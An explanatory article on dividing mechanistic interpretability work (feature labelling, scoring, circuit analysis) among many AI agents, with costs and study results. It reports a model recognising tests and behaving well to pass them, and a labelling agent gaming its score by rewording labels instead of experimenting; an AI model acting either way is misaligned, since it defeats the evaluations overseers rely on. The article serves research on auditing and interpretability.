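# Decomposing interpretability into many small parallel tasks for many AI instances

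## What is the argument for dividing interpretability among many AI instances?

Interpretability is the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. Developers design the procedure that trains a neural network, but they do not write the rules the network ends up following, and nobody can simply read those rules off the billions of numbers inside it. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the model's internal mechanisms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this branch, describes a gap between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow.

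One proposal for narrowing the gap is to have AI do the work. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and a developer can run thousands at the same time. An agent is an instance that uses tools and runs experiments over many steps instead of giving a single reply. If the study of a network, called the target model, can be split into many small jobs, each instance could take one.

### The parts of a network

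A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains small computing elements called neurons, and each neuron outputs one number, its activation, for every piece of text. To find out what a neuron does, a researcher can collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share. Sometimes they share nothing obvious. In a famous case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

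Many researchers therefore work with features. A feature is a direction in the network's activations that researchers take to stand for one concept. Suppose a layer had only three neurons and the direction for "month names" was (0.6, 0.8, 0). When the model reads the word "March", the three activations might be 3, 4 and 0. That is five times the direction, so the month feature is active with strength 5. The first two neurons represent the concept together, and both may also help represent other concepts.

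Three neurons allow only three directions at right angles to one another. If a network does better by storing more concepts than this, it has to place the extra ones at other angles, where they interfere with the rest. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that the network can avoid losing performance if each concept is rarely active. The superposition hypothesis is that networks do store more concepts than they have neurons by overlapping them in this way.

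The usual tool for pulling the overlapping directions apart is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of activations in a layer, the SAE looks for

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

where each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current text, and almost all of the *f*'s are zero. The number of features, *m*, can run to many thousands. The two sides are only approximately equal, and the difference is an error that no feature in the dictionary accounts for.

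An SAE produces directions without names, so somebody has to look at what activates each one and write a label, a short description of what the feature responds to or does, such as "month names". A label like this doesn't explain how the model uses the feature. A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. Given the prompt "The month after March is", a circuit might combine the month feature with a feature for "next in a sequence" to make "April" the most likely next word. A researcher can test this with an ablation, which means switching off part of the network to see what changes. If switching off the month feature stops the model from answering "April" but doesn't change its answers to unrelated prompts, then the feature helps cause the answer.

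An audit searches a model for unwanted behaviours or hidden goals. Chris Olah, one of the founders of interpretability, led a team at OpenAI that used a game to measure its progress on audits. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, another author's account of his thinking, describes the game. One researcher secretly modifies a network, for instance so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then has to work out the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Someone could also plant a fault in the month circuit, for instance by training the model to skip from May to July.

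Neurons, features, circuits and behaviours can all serve as units, a unit being the thing that one task is about.

### Four premises

The appeal of dividing the work is partly a matter of arithmetic. The version of GPT-2 that OpenAI studied in 2023, a very small language model by current standards, has 307,200 neurons. At ten minutes for each neuron, a person who works 2,000 hours a year would need more than 25 years to get through them. A thousand instances working at the same pace would need a little over two days. But this saving is available only if the work has the right shape. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

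1. Listing: people can write the work down as a large number of units.
2. Independence: an instance can finish the task on one unit without the result of any other task.
3. Reach: each task is within the ability of current AI, and someone can check the result.
4. Assembly: the results add up to the understanding that people want.

Neurons are the easiest to list, because the design of the network fixes their number. The list of features depends on the SAE, and a larger dictionary gives a longer list. Circuits have no ready-made list, so somebody has to choose a behaviour and trace the parts behind it. Audit tasks are even harder to list, because the behaviour that matters most may be one that nobody has thought to look for.

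How independent the tasks are also depends on the unit of work. An instance can label the month feature without knowing the label of a feature for colours. But an instance explaining the "April" circuit needs to know what the month feature stands for, so it must either find out for itself or wait for the instance labelling that feature. The more often instances have to wait, the less it helps to have thousands of them, which is why Nate Soares's distinction between parallel and serial research matters to the argument.

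The reach premise has had the most explicit defence. In a conference talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) called the field "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments run entirely on a computer and researchers can test the findings causally. For example, an agent that claims the month feature helps to produce "April" can switch the feature off and see whether the output changes. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* makes a similar argument. It expects AI to make safety-relevant progress in interpretability because a computer may be able to verify that progress automatically. It considers the same expectation unjustified, on the same timescale, for areas without such a check, such as corrigibility (whether an AI system accepts correction). It also says that simple automation of this kind may help only with safety problems that have a well-specified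 objective.

Sources disagree somewhat about how much automatic checks can verify. *You and Your Research Agent*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of several months' work with AI agents, contrasts research with software engineering, where a programmer can run tests to see whether the code passes. Goodfire argues that research has no equivalent signal, so an agent has trouble deciding when an experiment is complete and whether its conclusion is correct. The two positions are compatible if they concern different claims. For example, researchers can use an ablation to test whether "April" depends on the month feature, but not whether an explanation of the whole circuit is finished.

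Assembly is the premise that people most often leave unstated, although it is nearly part of the field's definition. A contributor to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published discussion, defines mechanistic interpretability as matching low-level components such as neurons or circuits to parts of algorithms that humans can understand, "and then working upward to build an overall understanding". The other three premises cover the first half of that definition. Even if they were all true and researchers had 307,200 correct labels, the researchers might still not know how GPT-2 completes a sentence.

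### Who has proposed it

The four-premise argument is a reconstruction. Several groups have proposed using AI for interpretability at scale, but each commits to only part of the argument.

In the earliest large attempt, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2. OpenAI argued that inspection by hand does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, and that a method relying on AI should improve as AI improves. The company presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research.

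This amounts to a clear endorsement of listing. OpenAI also assumed independence in practice, because it ran the same three steps on each neuron. On reach, it acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, and it hoped that better models and methods would help. It left assembly for the future, when it eventually wanted to find and explain entire circuits. It also acknowledged that its method described only the text that activates a neuron, not the neuron's downstream effects. OpenAI's own example is a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be preparing the model to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might be counting sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

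Researchers at MIT soon moved from a fixed procedure to agents. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Gordon (2024) reports on agents that investigate a function interactively and then describe what it does, and on a benchmark of functions that imitate the components of real networks. The agents could infer a function's structure but needed to improve at capturing local details. These results show how well agents can explain one component at a time, but not whether those explanations can be combined into an account of a whole network.

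Goodfire expects the field to arrive soon at "scaling laws" for interpretability. In AI, a scaling law is a regular relation between the resources developers use and the results they get. With such a law for interpretability, a developer could predict how much more interpretable, reliable and controllable a model would become with a given amount of computing power. Goodfire presents this as a belief and gives no measured curve.

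Goodfire's practical case for many agents is more modest and more specific. Several software agents building the same feature waste effort or get in one another's way. Several research agents can usefully take on the same open question, because they tend to try different approaches, and if they all reach the same conclusion they have replicated it. Agents can also pursue separate ideas at once, since research questions do not depend on one another "as tightly as engineering tasks", though this does not mean they are independent. Goodfire reports that one of the most common times to run experiments in parallel is right after a first experiment succeeds, when a researcher starts a set of follow-ups that had to wait for its result.

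Goodfire also doesn't claim that people can list the work in advance, and it thinks the most ambitious research questions can't be reduced to a checklist of steps. In one trial, it gave an agent a genomics model, an SAE for that model and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, with a single open-ended instruction to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. The agent chose which features to examine and reported, among others, a feature for ribosomal RNA that human researchers had already found and published.

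Fazl Barez, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a different plan in January 2026 in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. In his system, a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis asks for the reasons and receives an explanation in medical terms. If the doctor spots a mistaken assumption, an agent turns the objection into a hypothesis about the model's internals, locates the features or circuits responsible, compares several ways of editing them, makes the edit permanent and checks for side effects. The agent compares the editing methods in parallel, but the system handles one expert's correction at a time. Barez agrees that interpretability must scale, and he wants it to do so by accumulating these corrections. He describes the plan as a research agenda.

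Barez's view of how to assemble the results comes close to opposing the argument. Some existing tools summarise what a model is doing as a short list of independent concepts. Barez objects that a flat list loses the relations between concepts. For example, one concept may feed into another, which produces a behaviour only in combination with a third. He proposes recording these relations in a graph. A thousand instances that each returned one label would produce the kind of list he criticises, unless someone also assigned the task of finding the connections.

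Cammarata, now at Goodfire, is the most recent advocate of using large numbers of agents, and would have them experiment directly on a network's neurons and circuits rather than through an SAE.

### What the results have to add up to

None of these proposals settles whether the assembly premise is true, and the answer depends on what people want the understanding for. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats automated, ambitious and pragmatic interpretability as separate orientations within the field. Automated interpretability concerns who does the work, so a researcher could use it to pursue either of the other two, which are aims.

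*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* states the ambitious aim as fully understanding how neural networks work. The earlier account of Olah's views compares this to running a compiler in reverse, with researchers turning a network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah thought this possible for anyone willing to put in enough effort, for example by inspecting every neuron. Thousands of AI instances are an obvious way to supply that effort. But this aim also depends most heavily on the assembly premise, because the explanation has to cover every computation that uses the month feature, not only the one that helps to produce "April". If any connection goes unrecorded, the code is incomplete.

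Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues wrote that progress had disappointed them and that the goal still felt far out of reach. The obstacles they list include concepts that overlap across layers, persistent approximation error in SAEs, and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has disturbed. They do not rule out that complete reverse engineering will work with time and investment, but they plan instead to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that tracks progress on it, and try the simplest methods first.

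Their leading example comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and found a rate of 0%, but the model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Researchers then found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers' understanding of the model's internals was very incomplete, but it was enough to repair the test.

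The assembly premise is easy to satisfy for an aim of this kind, because each finding is useful by itself. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, expressed a similar view in a July 2025 interview. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises Nanda's view as being that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be a real help, provided that other safety techniques fill the gaps.

The same example weakens the case for working through a list of parts. The direction that Anthropic's researchers subtracted came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Nanda and colleagues conclude that SAEs are good for discovering things nobody expected, but that a researcher with a clear question is better off building a dataset for it. A pragmatic team with a thousand instances would probably have them investigate questions about behaviour before labelling features.

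Some practical aims still need nearly complete coverage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to "systematically block all jailbreaks", which are tricks that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden. A single success among a thousand instances is enough to find a hidden goal, but if all thousand find nothing, the strength of the evidence that the model has no hidden goals depends on where they looked.

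The main objection to dividing the work is that some mechanisms may not belong to any one unit. Compositional mechanisms involve several features that have an effect only in combination, cross-layer mechanisms run through many stages of the network, and emergent mechanisms appear only when many parts operate together. Every instance could then describe its own unit correctly and still miss such a mechanism.

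## How are features labelled one by one, and how good are the labels?

Researchers have divided labelling into small tasks more thoroughly than any other part of interpretability. A program collects text that activates one neuron or feature, a language model proposes a label, and a language model then tests the label on other text. Researchers have run this process on millions of neurons and features, so its costs and failures are well documented.

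### From activating text to a label

The first step is to run a large body of text through the target model and record each feature's activation on every token (a word or piece of a word). *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) used 10 million tokens. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in an average layer never activated on this text, so there were no examples to label them from. With text closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1%.

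The second step is to show some of the activating passages to a language model and ask what they have in common. EleutherAI, the research group behind the most widely used software for this, puts the active tokens between markers. In one of its examples, the marked phrases in three passages are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and a reasonable label would be "idioms". Paulo and colleagues gave the model 40 passages of 32 tokens for each feature. Features that depend on text a page earlier would be hard to label from such short passages, and the team left them for future work.

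A model given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly tends to write a narrow label that fits those passages and misses the weaker ones. If it is given passages from the whole range of activations, the label covers more cases but can become too vague to mean much. Paulo and colleagues found both problems.

### Scoring the label

The third step tests whether the label predicts what the feature does on new text. In all three common scores, a language model called the scorer reads the label and makes predictions.

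OpenAI introduced the simulation score in 2023. The scorer guesses the feature's activation on every token of a passage, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. If *a* stands for the real activation on a token and *p* for the guess, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages, the score is

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √( Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² )

Suppose the month feature has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 5 on the words "We met in March". A scorer given the label "month names" might guess 0, 0, 0 and 8. The correlation is 1, because it depends on whether the guesses rise and fall with the activations, not on how large the guesses are. If the scorer also guessed 8 for "met", the correlation would drop to about 0.58.

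Simulation is expensive, because the scorer has to produce a number for every token. EleutherAI proposed two cheaper scores. For detection, the scorer reads whole passages and answers yes or no to whether each one activates the feature. For fuzzing, the passages come with some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marked tokens are the ones the label describes. Researchers usually report both as balanced accuracy:

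balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of correct items accepted + share of incorrect items rejected)

Guessing at random gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer with a perfect label gets 1.

EleutherAI shows how labels can fail using the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it fits every activating passage but also many others. "Stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". Whether detection catches the broad label depends on the inactive passages in the test. If they are random text, hardly any will contain "stop", so the scorer will reject nearly all of them and the label will score close to 1. If they all contain "stop" in other contexts, such as "the bus stop", the scorer will accept them all and the label will score 0.5.

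This matters because a typical SAE feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of passages, according to Paulo and colleagues. If a feature is active in 100 of a million passages (0.01%), and its label lets the scorer judge 90% of active passages and 90% of inactive ones correctly, the label has a high balanced accuracy of 0.9. But the scorer would mark 90 active passages and 99,990 inactive ones as active, so it would be right about fewer than one in a thousand of the passages it marked. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, observe that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and they use similarity search to find test sentences that expose this.

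### Why no label needs another

An instance can label the month feature without seeing any other feature's label. It needs instructions, passages where the feature is active and passages where it isn't. Scoring the label takes more passages of the same kind. All the tasks use the same activation records, but a program can produce these in one pass before labelling starts. The instances can then work through the features in any order or all at the same time, and a bad label for one feature doesn't affect the others. This is true even when EleutherAI takes harder test passages from similar features, because it finds those features by comparing their directions in the SAE, not their labels.

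Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent called DAFI that keeps notes on which repairs worked for earlier features and uses them on later ones. They had it interpret 120 features in sequence and tested it along the way on a fixed set of other features. The share on which it met all their criteria rose from 58% to 92%, so an instance without such notes would do worse than one with experience. But most of the improvement came within the first 20 features, and the notes also helped with a different target model. A team could therefore have one instance work through a few dozen features and then give its notes to thousands of others, which would delay the parallel work only briefly.

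### Scale and cost

In July 2024, just over a year after OpenAI's run on GPT-2, EleutherAI released its software, now called Delphi, and estimated the cost of labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features. In October 2024 the research lab Transluce published labels for all 458,752 neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes these labels. Automatic labelling has since become a routine service. Neuronpedia, a public website where people browse features, announced labels for the much larger Llama 3.3 70B in its *fall update*.

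The human expert who wrote comparison labels for Transluce took 3.6 minutes per neuron. Transluce's automatic labels cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. For that price, the system wrote 25 candidate labels for each direction of a neuron's activation, positive and negative, and kept the one with the best simulation score.

EleutherAI's method is much cheaper because a model writes each label once. EleutherAI estimated that labelling the 1.5 million features with an open model would cost about $1,300, or under a tenth of a cent each, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Agents cost more because they run experiments before settling on a label. An agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built in a research programme in autumn 2025 cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando,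 2026) describes InterpAgent, which is far cheaper to run with a small model. The table applies each price to the same 1.5 million units.

| Method | Cost per unit | Cost of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, one label, open model | $0.0009 | $1,300 |
| EleutherAI, one label, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.006 | $8,500 |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $9,150 |
| Transluce, best of 25 labels | $0.046 | $69,000 |
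| InterpAgent with GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.12 | $186,000 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent | $0.39 to $1.70 | $585,000 to $2.55 million |

The low figures can be misleading because checking a label properly costs more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing labels for a million features costs $200. Fuzzing those labels on 100 passages each, with an open model as the scorer, would cost about $6,800, or 34 times as much. At that rate, EleutherAI's $1,300 would not cover a test of this size on 1.5 million features.

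A large AI company can afford even the most expensive row, but establishing whether the labels are worth having is harder.

### How good the labels look

Better labels can't account for all of the rise in simulation scores since 2023. OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 averaged 0.151, while Transluce's scored 0.61, ahead of the human expert's 0.55. But Transluce labelled a different model and used a new scorer it had trained. When Choi and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the scorer instead, Transluce's labels averaged 0.38 and the human expert's 0.34.

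The scores partly agree with human judgement. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well 81 labels described the activating text, and compared the ratings with the scores. On a scale where 1 means two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, fuzzing reached 0.69, simulation 0.60 and detection 0.59. A score of this kind can sort a large batch of labels into better and worse ones, but it will misplace many individual labels.

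*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test to OpenAI's best labels, with discouraging results. It took the 0.6% of neurons whose labels had scored highest in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* and treated each label as a prediction of when the neuron would be active. The precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations did not occur.

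Parkhamchuk and Payne checked newer labels by hand. They took the first 50 features from an SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, had Delphi label them, and judged each label against five criteria. A good label had to cover most of the feature's activations, be one or two sentences long, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed:

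- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described the text that activates a feature when the feature is better described by its effect on output.
- Two were simply wrong. One said "short substrings" where the real pattern was tokens ending in the letter "u".
- Three were unclear or far too long. One spent 89 words listing days and time ranges, where the researchers needed 14.

The list of failures is informative because most of them look fixable by an agent, though the sample was only fifty features from one layer of a small model and the researchers chose the criteria themselves. An agent could test sentences just outside a label's scope to see if the label is too broad, or artificially strengthen a feature and see how the output changes.

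### An agent that didn't help

Parkhamchuk and Payne built that agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and gave it a tool for each type of failure. It could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write sentences meant to disprove its own hypothesis, and amplify or suppress the feature while the target model generated text. It could also score a label and revise it. The researchers compared its labels on 27 features with Delphi's one-shot labels and with labels by human experts who had similar tools. The third score in their comparison, embedding, measures how close a label is to passages that activate the feature when a small model turns both into lists of numbers.

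| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (one-shot) | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The agent cost hundreds of times as much and did slightly worse. More surprisingly, the experts' labels came last by a wide margin, even though the experts wrote them to meet the five criteria and Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them the best of the three sets by those criteria.

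Individual features suggest why the experts' labels scored lower than Delphi's. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The human label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Another feature predicts that the next word will relate to applications. The human expert recognized this, but the resulting label scored 55%, while Delphi's label described the preceding text and scored 85.5%. The experts had looked at weak activations, which make up more than 98% of all activations and are much messier than the strong ones. They therefore added qualifications to their labels that the scorer had trouble applying.

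The embedding scores support this reading. They don't require a language model to apply the label as a rule, and the human labels were less than two points behind on them. The human labels fell further behind only when a scorer had to follow the label's wording. Some human labels may also have just been less accurate, and the study has no independent judge who could rule that out.

In Transluce's experiment, a human expert could see the simulation score and rewrite labels to improve it, and the expert's labels scored only slightly below the automatic ones. So people can come close to an automatic labeller when they write for the scorer, but they score far lower when they write for other people.

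The agent wrote its labels to score well, and this distorted its work. On one feature it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded the label 45 times to try to gain two more percentage points, without running another experiment. The researchers had built a tool for amplifying a feature to address the most consistent failure of automatic labels, but the agent rarely used it, because finding an effect on output doesn't improve detection or fuzzing scores. In several runs it reached a correct label and then revised it into a worse one. As the researchers adjusted its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script beat both the agent and Delphi by trying several labelling strategies and keeping the label that scored best. Parkhamchuk and Payne concluded that everything they tried drifted towards gaming the score.

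The agent improved on Delphi's labels in ways that the average scores don't show. It produced better labels in some cases where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi labelled one feature as responding to the preposition "on", but the agent correctly found that it responds to nouns related to television. The agent's labels were also usually shorter and easier to read.

### Are the features at fault?

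Parkhamchuk and Payne also suspect that some labels score poorly because of the features themselves. The label "month names in temporal contexts" scored 95% on detection and 99% on fuzzing for one feature, while an equally broad label, "function words in narrative text", scored 39% and 68% for another. To check this more generally, they grouped the 27 features by how much of each feature's activation came from its single most common token. The best label from any method averaged 91.6% for features where one token accounted for at least half of the activation, and 76.7% for features where no token accounted for even a tenth. Each of these two groups had only five features.

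They think this is because many features have no tidy description. An SAE may split one concept between several features, or leave arbitrary gaps in a feature where another one takes over, and some features are polysemantic. If so, a better labeller can't help much. They call their evidence for this weak, which seems right. The same scorer evaluated every method, so the ceiling may come from the scorer rather than the features. The agent also optimised the score that Delphi's labels do well on, so it isn't surprising that the same features were difficult for both methods.

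A low score doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for distinguishing the two. Three language models label each feature independently, three metrics score the labels, and a person examines where the results agree and disagree. The person then decides whether a failed label missed a pattern in the spelling, missed a pattern in the context, or could not have succeeded because the feature's activations are incoherent. A classifier extends these decisions from a small sample to the rest of the dictionary. The paper also includes a fault in which two features split a concept between them at random. Each feature looks sensible alone, so finding this fault requires comparing them.

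### Systems that report gains

Several other groups have found that agents improve labels. An early hint came in 2023, when OpenAI raised label scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and use them to revise its labels.

InterpAgent starts from a one-shot label and revises it in up to four rounds. In each round it writes sentences that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, runs them through the target model, and proposes a new label based on which predictions were wrong. It then ranks all the labels on seven metrics, including detection and fuzzing, and averages the ranks. For one feature that responds to informal French, the one-shot label was about knowledge and understanding of technology, and revision corrected it. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3%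 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

The French example shows that revision can correct a bad label, but these win rates are poor evidence that it usually does. After four rounds there are five labels, and only one of them is the original, so a revised label would come first 80% of the time if all five were equally good. Gemini's revised labels won about that often. GPT-4o mini's did worse than chance, since the original label won 36.6% of the contests instead of the expected 20%. Only Claude's revisions did better than chance, by about three percentage points on 60 features. The system also used the same metrics to guide the revisions and to judge them.

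*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) labels neurons, starting from the premise that a neuron can have several meanings (polysemanticity). One agent writes a long description of everything that seems to activate a neuron. A second splits the description into separate conditions, and a third groups the conditions by meaning. Neurons averaged between two and six meanings, depending on the model and layer. A fourth agent improves the label for each meaning over up to five rounds, writing eight candidates in each round and keeping the one with the best simulation score. The researchers tested the method on 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. The improvement stage raised the correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

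That comparison is with a version of NeuronScope that lacks the last stage. The full version can choose from up to 40 candidates for each meaning, and the reduced version has no such choice. Choi and colleagues had already shown that drawing more candidates and keeping the best raises the average score along a predictable curve, so some of NeuronScope's gain may come from the extra draws and not from the agent learning from its scores. The researchers compare NeuronScope's labels with Transluce's only by showing examples side by side.

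*Multi-shot AutoInterp* focuses on features that had seemed difficult to interpret. Its agents form hypotheses, test them on new text and revise them based on the activations. They achieved 7.7% higher prediction accuracy than existing methods and explained some features that had puzzled the researchers, such as one that is active on tokens expressing a parallel between ideas. The paper suggests that many features thought to be uninterpretable can be explained with more than one attempt.

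DAFI has the most informative test of a label against the network itself. A language model reads the label and writes sentences that should activate the feature, along with closely related ones that should not. Using related sentences instead of random text makes it harder for a vague label to score well. The target model then processes both groups. If *A* is the share of the first group that activates the feature and *B* is the share of the second group that doesn't, the score is 2*AB*/(*A* + *B*). A label that is too broad might have *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.5, for a score of 0.67. On 100 features, DAFI raised the score of its own first labels from 82.1% to 91.4%. *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that also tests several hypotheses for each feature, scored 78.3%.

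### Why the results differ

The studies disagree largely because they made different comparisons. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent with established software that already did well on the chosen scores. InterpAgent and NeuronScope compared their labels with one-shot or unrevised labels from their own systems, and each kept the labels that did best on the scores it then reported. Parkhamchuk and Payne's script shows how much such selection can raise scores without any investigation.

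The gains also depend on how hard the features are to label. An agent can hardly improve a label like "month names", so a study of randomly chosen features will show smaller gains than one that, like *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, picks hard cases. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also trailed Delphi slightly on their five most diffuse features.

The model's strength probably contributes to the difference too. Claude Haiku 4.5 forgot what it had learned during long runs, and these runs helped only when the researchers gave it a tool for saving notes. DAFI ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model. No study has given both agents the same model, features and scores, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model.

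The studies provide fair evidence that experiments improve labels for some features, but weak evidence for running an agent on every feature in a dictionary. Labelling all the features with a simpler method first, then running an agent only on the failures, would take much less compute. EleutherAI suggested something similar in 2024. But the first pass has to identify its own failures, which again depends on the scores.

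### What a high score proves

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives another reason for caution about scores. Chen examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features. The software had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the token with that activation was nearly always the ninth. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked, without using the label, had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

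Neuronpedia had not kept the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the inactive passages fell at random instead, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' scores. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on where they fall, scored 0.969.

The scorers may not have relied on the position of the mark. Chen found only 16 items per scorer where it pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely followed it on those. He also removed the clue by cutting passages at random places. Using a simulation score and a different scorer, he then obtained a correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 after shuffling the labels between features. So the labels do contain information about their features, but a fuzzing score of 0.84 can't demonstrate this when a rule that ignores the label scores higher.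 Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule next to every label score.

### What a feature does to the output

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test how well a label predicts when a feature is active. Like OpenAI's original method, they don't test whether the label describes the feature's effect on the model's output. EleutherAI found a feature that is active on an unremarkable mix of function words and punctuation, and that makes words like "she" and "her" more likely to come next.

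Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they looked at are better described by their effect on output, and that every automatic method they tried labels these wrongly. Paulo and colleagues developed a score for such features. They strengthen the feature while the target model writes, and measure whether the resulting text makes the label easier for another model to guess. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, so some features that look uninterpretable may be interpretable by their effect on output.

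DAFI writes a label for a feature's input, a label for its output, and a description of how the two are connected. Its output labels scored 66.7%, against 27.8% for an earlier method that did not revise its labels. Liu, Li and colleagues then compared the input and output of 215 features with good labels for both, and found that the two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the features. For example, one feature is active on text about tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. Another is active on the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", but no one could establish why.

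The 70.7% and the 15% don't conflict. The 70.7% counts features whose activating text and effect on the output have different meanings, and "tourism" would still be a good label for when the first of these is active. The 15% counts features that shouldn't be labelled from their activating text. The 70.7% matters more to anyone hoping to explain behaviour with labels, because a correct label for what activates a feature usually leaves out what the feature does. The tasks stay independent even if instances label both the activating text and the effect, since an instance can strengthen one feature and read the output without knowing any other label. However, it will see only what that feature does when the rest of the network is left alone.

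*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used automatic labels to study how AI agents behaved in a strategic environment. Single features were often uninteresting or of no practical use, even when their labels were right. A language model discarded the uninteresting ones and grouped the rest by shared contexts and behaviours, which made them useful. Unlike labelling, this grouping can't begin until an instance has the labels.

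## Can circuits be analysed one at a time?

An instance can label one feature without knowing anything about the others. The parts of a circuit are connected, so an explanation of one may depend on what another does. Analysing a circuit means finding which parts of the network contribute to a computation, then explaining what each one does. Researchers have largely automated the first step, and in 2026 two groups tested how well AI agents do the second.

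Many circuit studies work with parts larger than neurons or features. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, for example from a name to the end of the sentence. The MLP block, which contains the layer's neurons, processes the information at each position. Both add their output to a running total that every later layer can read, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a head in layer 9.

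### The indirect-object circuit

One of the most closely studied circuits identifies the indirect object of a sentence. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, does this mainly with 26 heads in seven groups. These heads detect that "John" appears twice, exclude it and copy the remaining name. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, and the last column gives the group that the researchers had to find first.

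| Group | Heads | What they do | Found after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output | – |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Make the name they read less likely | – |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers away from the repeated name | Name movers |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over if the name movers are off | Name movers |
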